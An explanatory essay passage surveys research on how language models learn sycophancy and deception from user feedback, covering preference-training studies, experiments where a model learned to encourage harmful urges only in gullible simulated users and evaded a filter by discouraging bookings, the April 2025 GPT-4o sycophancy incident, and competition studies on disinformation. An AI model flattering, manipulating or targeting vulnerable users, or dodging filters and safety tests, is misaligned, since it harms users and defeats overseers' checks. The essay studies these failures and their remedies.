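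In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that three small models had most of their sycophancy before any training on preferences. The models' developers had released a version from each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. One model's largest increase after the example-answer stage, 11.7 points, came from a stage that rewarded answers software could verify rather than answers people liked.

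This is strong evidence against blaming preference training alone, at least for small models. Human approval may still have contributed indirectly, because many of the example answers came from larger models that had gone through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, also examined whether the claims users wanted agreement with were valid. In Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 percent. Part of this preference was harmless, because voters liked agreement with true claims. But when users made invalid claims about morality or personal conflicts, the margin in favor of agreement grew to 23 percentage points. In a dataset of choices by annotators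 from five countries, the less agreeable answer to such claims won slightly more often.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement most when they rate answers to their own questions, as Arena's visitors do. They did not test this, and the two collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether they are right.

### Learning which users to deceive

Chai had trained its chatbots on what customers did, and other companies had begun to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training could produce if some users rewarded harmful replies. They used simulated users because experimenting on real ones would have been costly and possibly unethical. The training repeated four steps:

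1. A language model took one of many thousands of prepared situations and replied to the user.
2. A second language model played the user and rated the conversation.
3. The researchers labeled the conversations with especially high ratings as good examples and those with especially low ratings as bad ones.
4. They trained the first model on these examples and started again with the new version.

The main model, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training and behaved well at the start in nearly all the situations. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

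| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
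| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had instructed the model to deceive anyone. The model's replies varied slightly by chance, and training made the better-rated ones more likely.

However, the researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful replies to earn good ratings, and they call the third situation unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what behavior training can produce when users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users reward them.

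In a further test, the team made only some of the therapist's users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their urges. The other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges and to give everyone else sound advice. When the researchers showed it two users who differed only in these traits, it gave them opposite advice. The result also held when the descriptions differed in some other way and did not mention gullibility.

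The highest possible average rating came from treating the two groups differently. A developer who watched only the average would have seen it improve.

One of the two safeguards the team tried, adding examples from safety training, did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without this safeguard, training often left those scores unchanged. When just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

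The other safeguard used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every situation. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. But the model still had an incentive to hide the failure, so it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

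The researchers found similar harm with larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but never tested real users. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence from human evaluators, in a less alarming setting. After training on their feedback, models wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

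### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, six months after Williams and colleagues' paper, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on April 28 it began restoring the earlier version.

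OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

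OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and the company's launch checks included no test for it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' approval rather than the testers' impressions.

Users' approval in the trial was a poor check on the GPT-4o update. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between answers, so it was likely to favor the same behavior that the new training signal had encouraged. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

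The incident is good evidence that tests of approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without those ratings. Memory may also have contributed. In a test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points, even with no further training.

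OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even if users in a trial prefer the new version.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to the conditions of a contest, because its models had to win an audience's vote. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, two campaign statements for a candidate or two social media posts about a news article. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who each picked the text they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning text. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

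The trained model then competed against its original version, and GPT-4o checked both models' texts for false or misleading claims. These results are for the second version of the training. A gain of five points means the trained model won 55 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain over original, points | Texts flagged before, % | Texts flagged after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3 8B | +0.5 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
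| Sales | Llama 3.1 8B | +5.9 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen3 8B | +3.0 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 8B | +4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen3 8B | +7.5 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 8B | +2.4 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from two different versions of the training. The 14 percent is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times for each model, and two of the three checks gave 2.54 percent both before and after training. This is very little evidence that training made Llama's sales pitches more deceptive. The abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation.

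Qwen's social media posts provide much better evidence. The share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, and all three checks confirmed the increase. In one post, the model changed a reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. The increase was smaller but still clear when El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age and income. But Llama, given the same training, gained more attention while spreading less disinformation, so pleasing this audience did not require more of it.

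With the second audience, populist campaign language and misleading sales claims increased again, but disinformation in the election texts did not change on average. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. Training another copy on randomly chosen texts would have shown whether the audience's choices caused the changes, or whether any further training of this kind makes a model less careful.

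Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the result with simulated customers. This supports using simulated audiences to predict sales appeal, but it doesn't show that people preferred the descriptions because of their false claims. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, whereas real customers can look up a product and punish a seller who lied.

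Later studies of competition also found mixed results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bid against one another for contracts and could rewrite their own instructions. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the bidders learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. But most of them were already deceptive before they adapted. Explicit permission to deceive led to more deception without improving their results, and in one set of contests the win rate fell from 80 to 66 percent. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning had no clear effect on how often a model lied, whether the reward favored business results or honesty. Fifty steps may have been too few to show an effect.

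### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy for rewarding agreement with false beliefs too much is to reduce the reward, and Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model endorses a user's mistake. They prove that, with the right penalty, training leaves sycophancy no higher than before and otherwise changes the model's behavior as little as possible. They did not train a model this way. The method needs software that reliably detects agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses, much as the booking model found a way around its filter.

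Another approach, described in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), bases the reward on the model's own answers instead of human ratings. The model answers a question many times and predicts what its other answers will be, and the reward depends on how each answer and prediction compare with the rest of the group. Under some conditions, an honest answer receives a higher reward on average than a sycophantic one. The method reduced sycophancy on the one dataset the researchers tried, but rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, which they could not explain. The method also can't correct a model whose honest answer is wrong.

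Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from a more representative group of people and checking how often the chosen answers endorse false claims. Yang and colleagues would start earlier in training, with the example answers. The proposals are compatible, since sycophancy seems to enter at more than one stage.

### How far the comparison with contests goes

In both the experiments and the contests, people favored replies whose faults they couldn't see or were willing to excuse. Joseph Weintraub's jokes covered for his program's failure to understand the judge, and the booking model's remark about the weather covered for a failed booking. In both settings, the score rewarded behavior that already existed in some form.

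The people who built contest programs mostly wrote the evasions by hand and knew what they were for. Jason Hutchens published the steps HeX used to dodge questions. Weintraub knew what his program couldn't do, so he could tell Shieber how to expose it as a program. There were exceptions, such as MILABOT, which learned from ratings to favor safe, generic replies.

Training can produce evasive behavior that nobody wrote or asked for. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and its task did not mention sycophancy. Its instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small model to emphasize twenty such values, and other copies to do the opposite. The first group agreed inappropriately with users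 39.9 percent of the time, and the second group 36.9 percent. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it. With twenty values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

Asking a trained model to explain its behavior is a poor substitute for asking a builder. When Williams and colleagues had their model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Other research has found that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* warns that methods that detect models deliberately trained to mislead may not detect models that learned to do so by accident.

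Another difference is that the Loebner Prize's organizers wanted programs to deceive people by passing for human, whereas developers don't want their chatbots to flatter users. The games and quizzes of the 2017 Alexa Prize are a closer parallel to flattery because they raised ratings without giving Amazon the conversations it wanted, although Amazon could easily see and ban them.

Learned behavior can be much harder to detect than programmed behavior. Weintraub's program told jokes to every judge, even those who found them tiresome, so any transcript would have revealed its method. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment gave harmful advice to only a few users. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 percent chance of seeing none of theirs.
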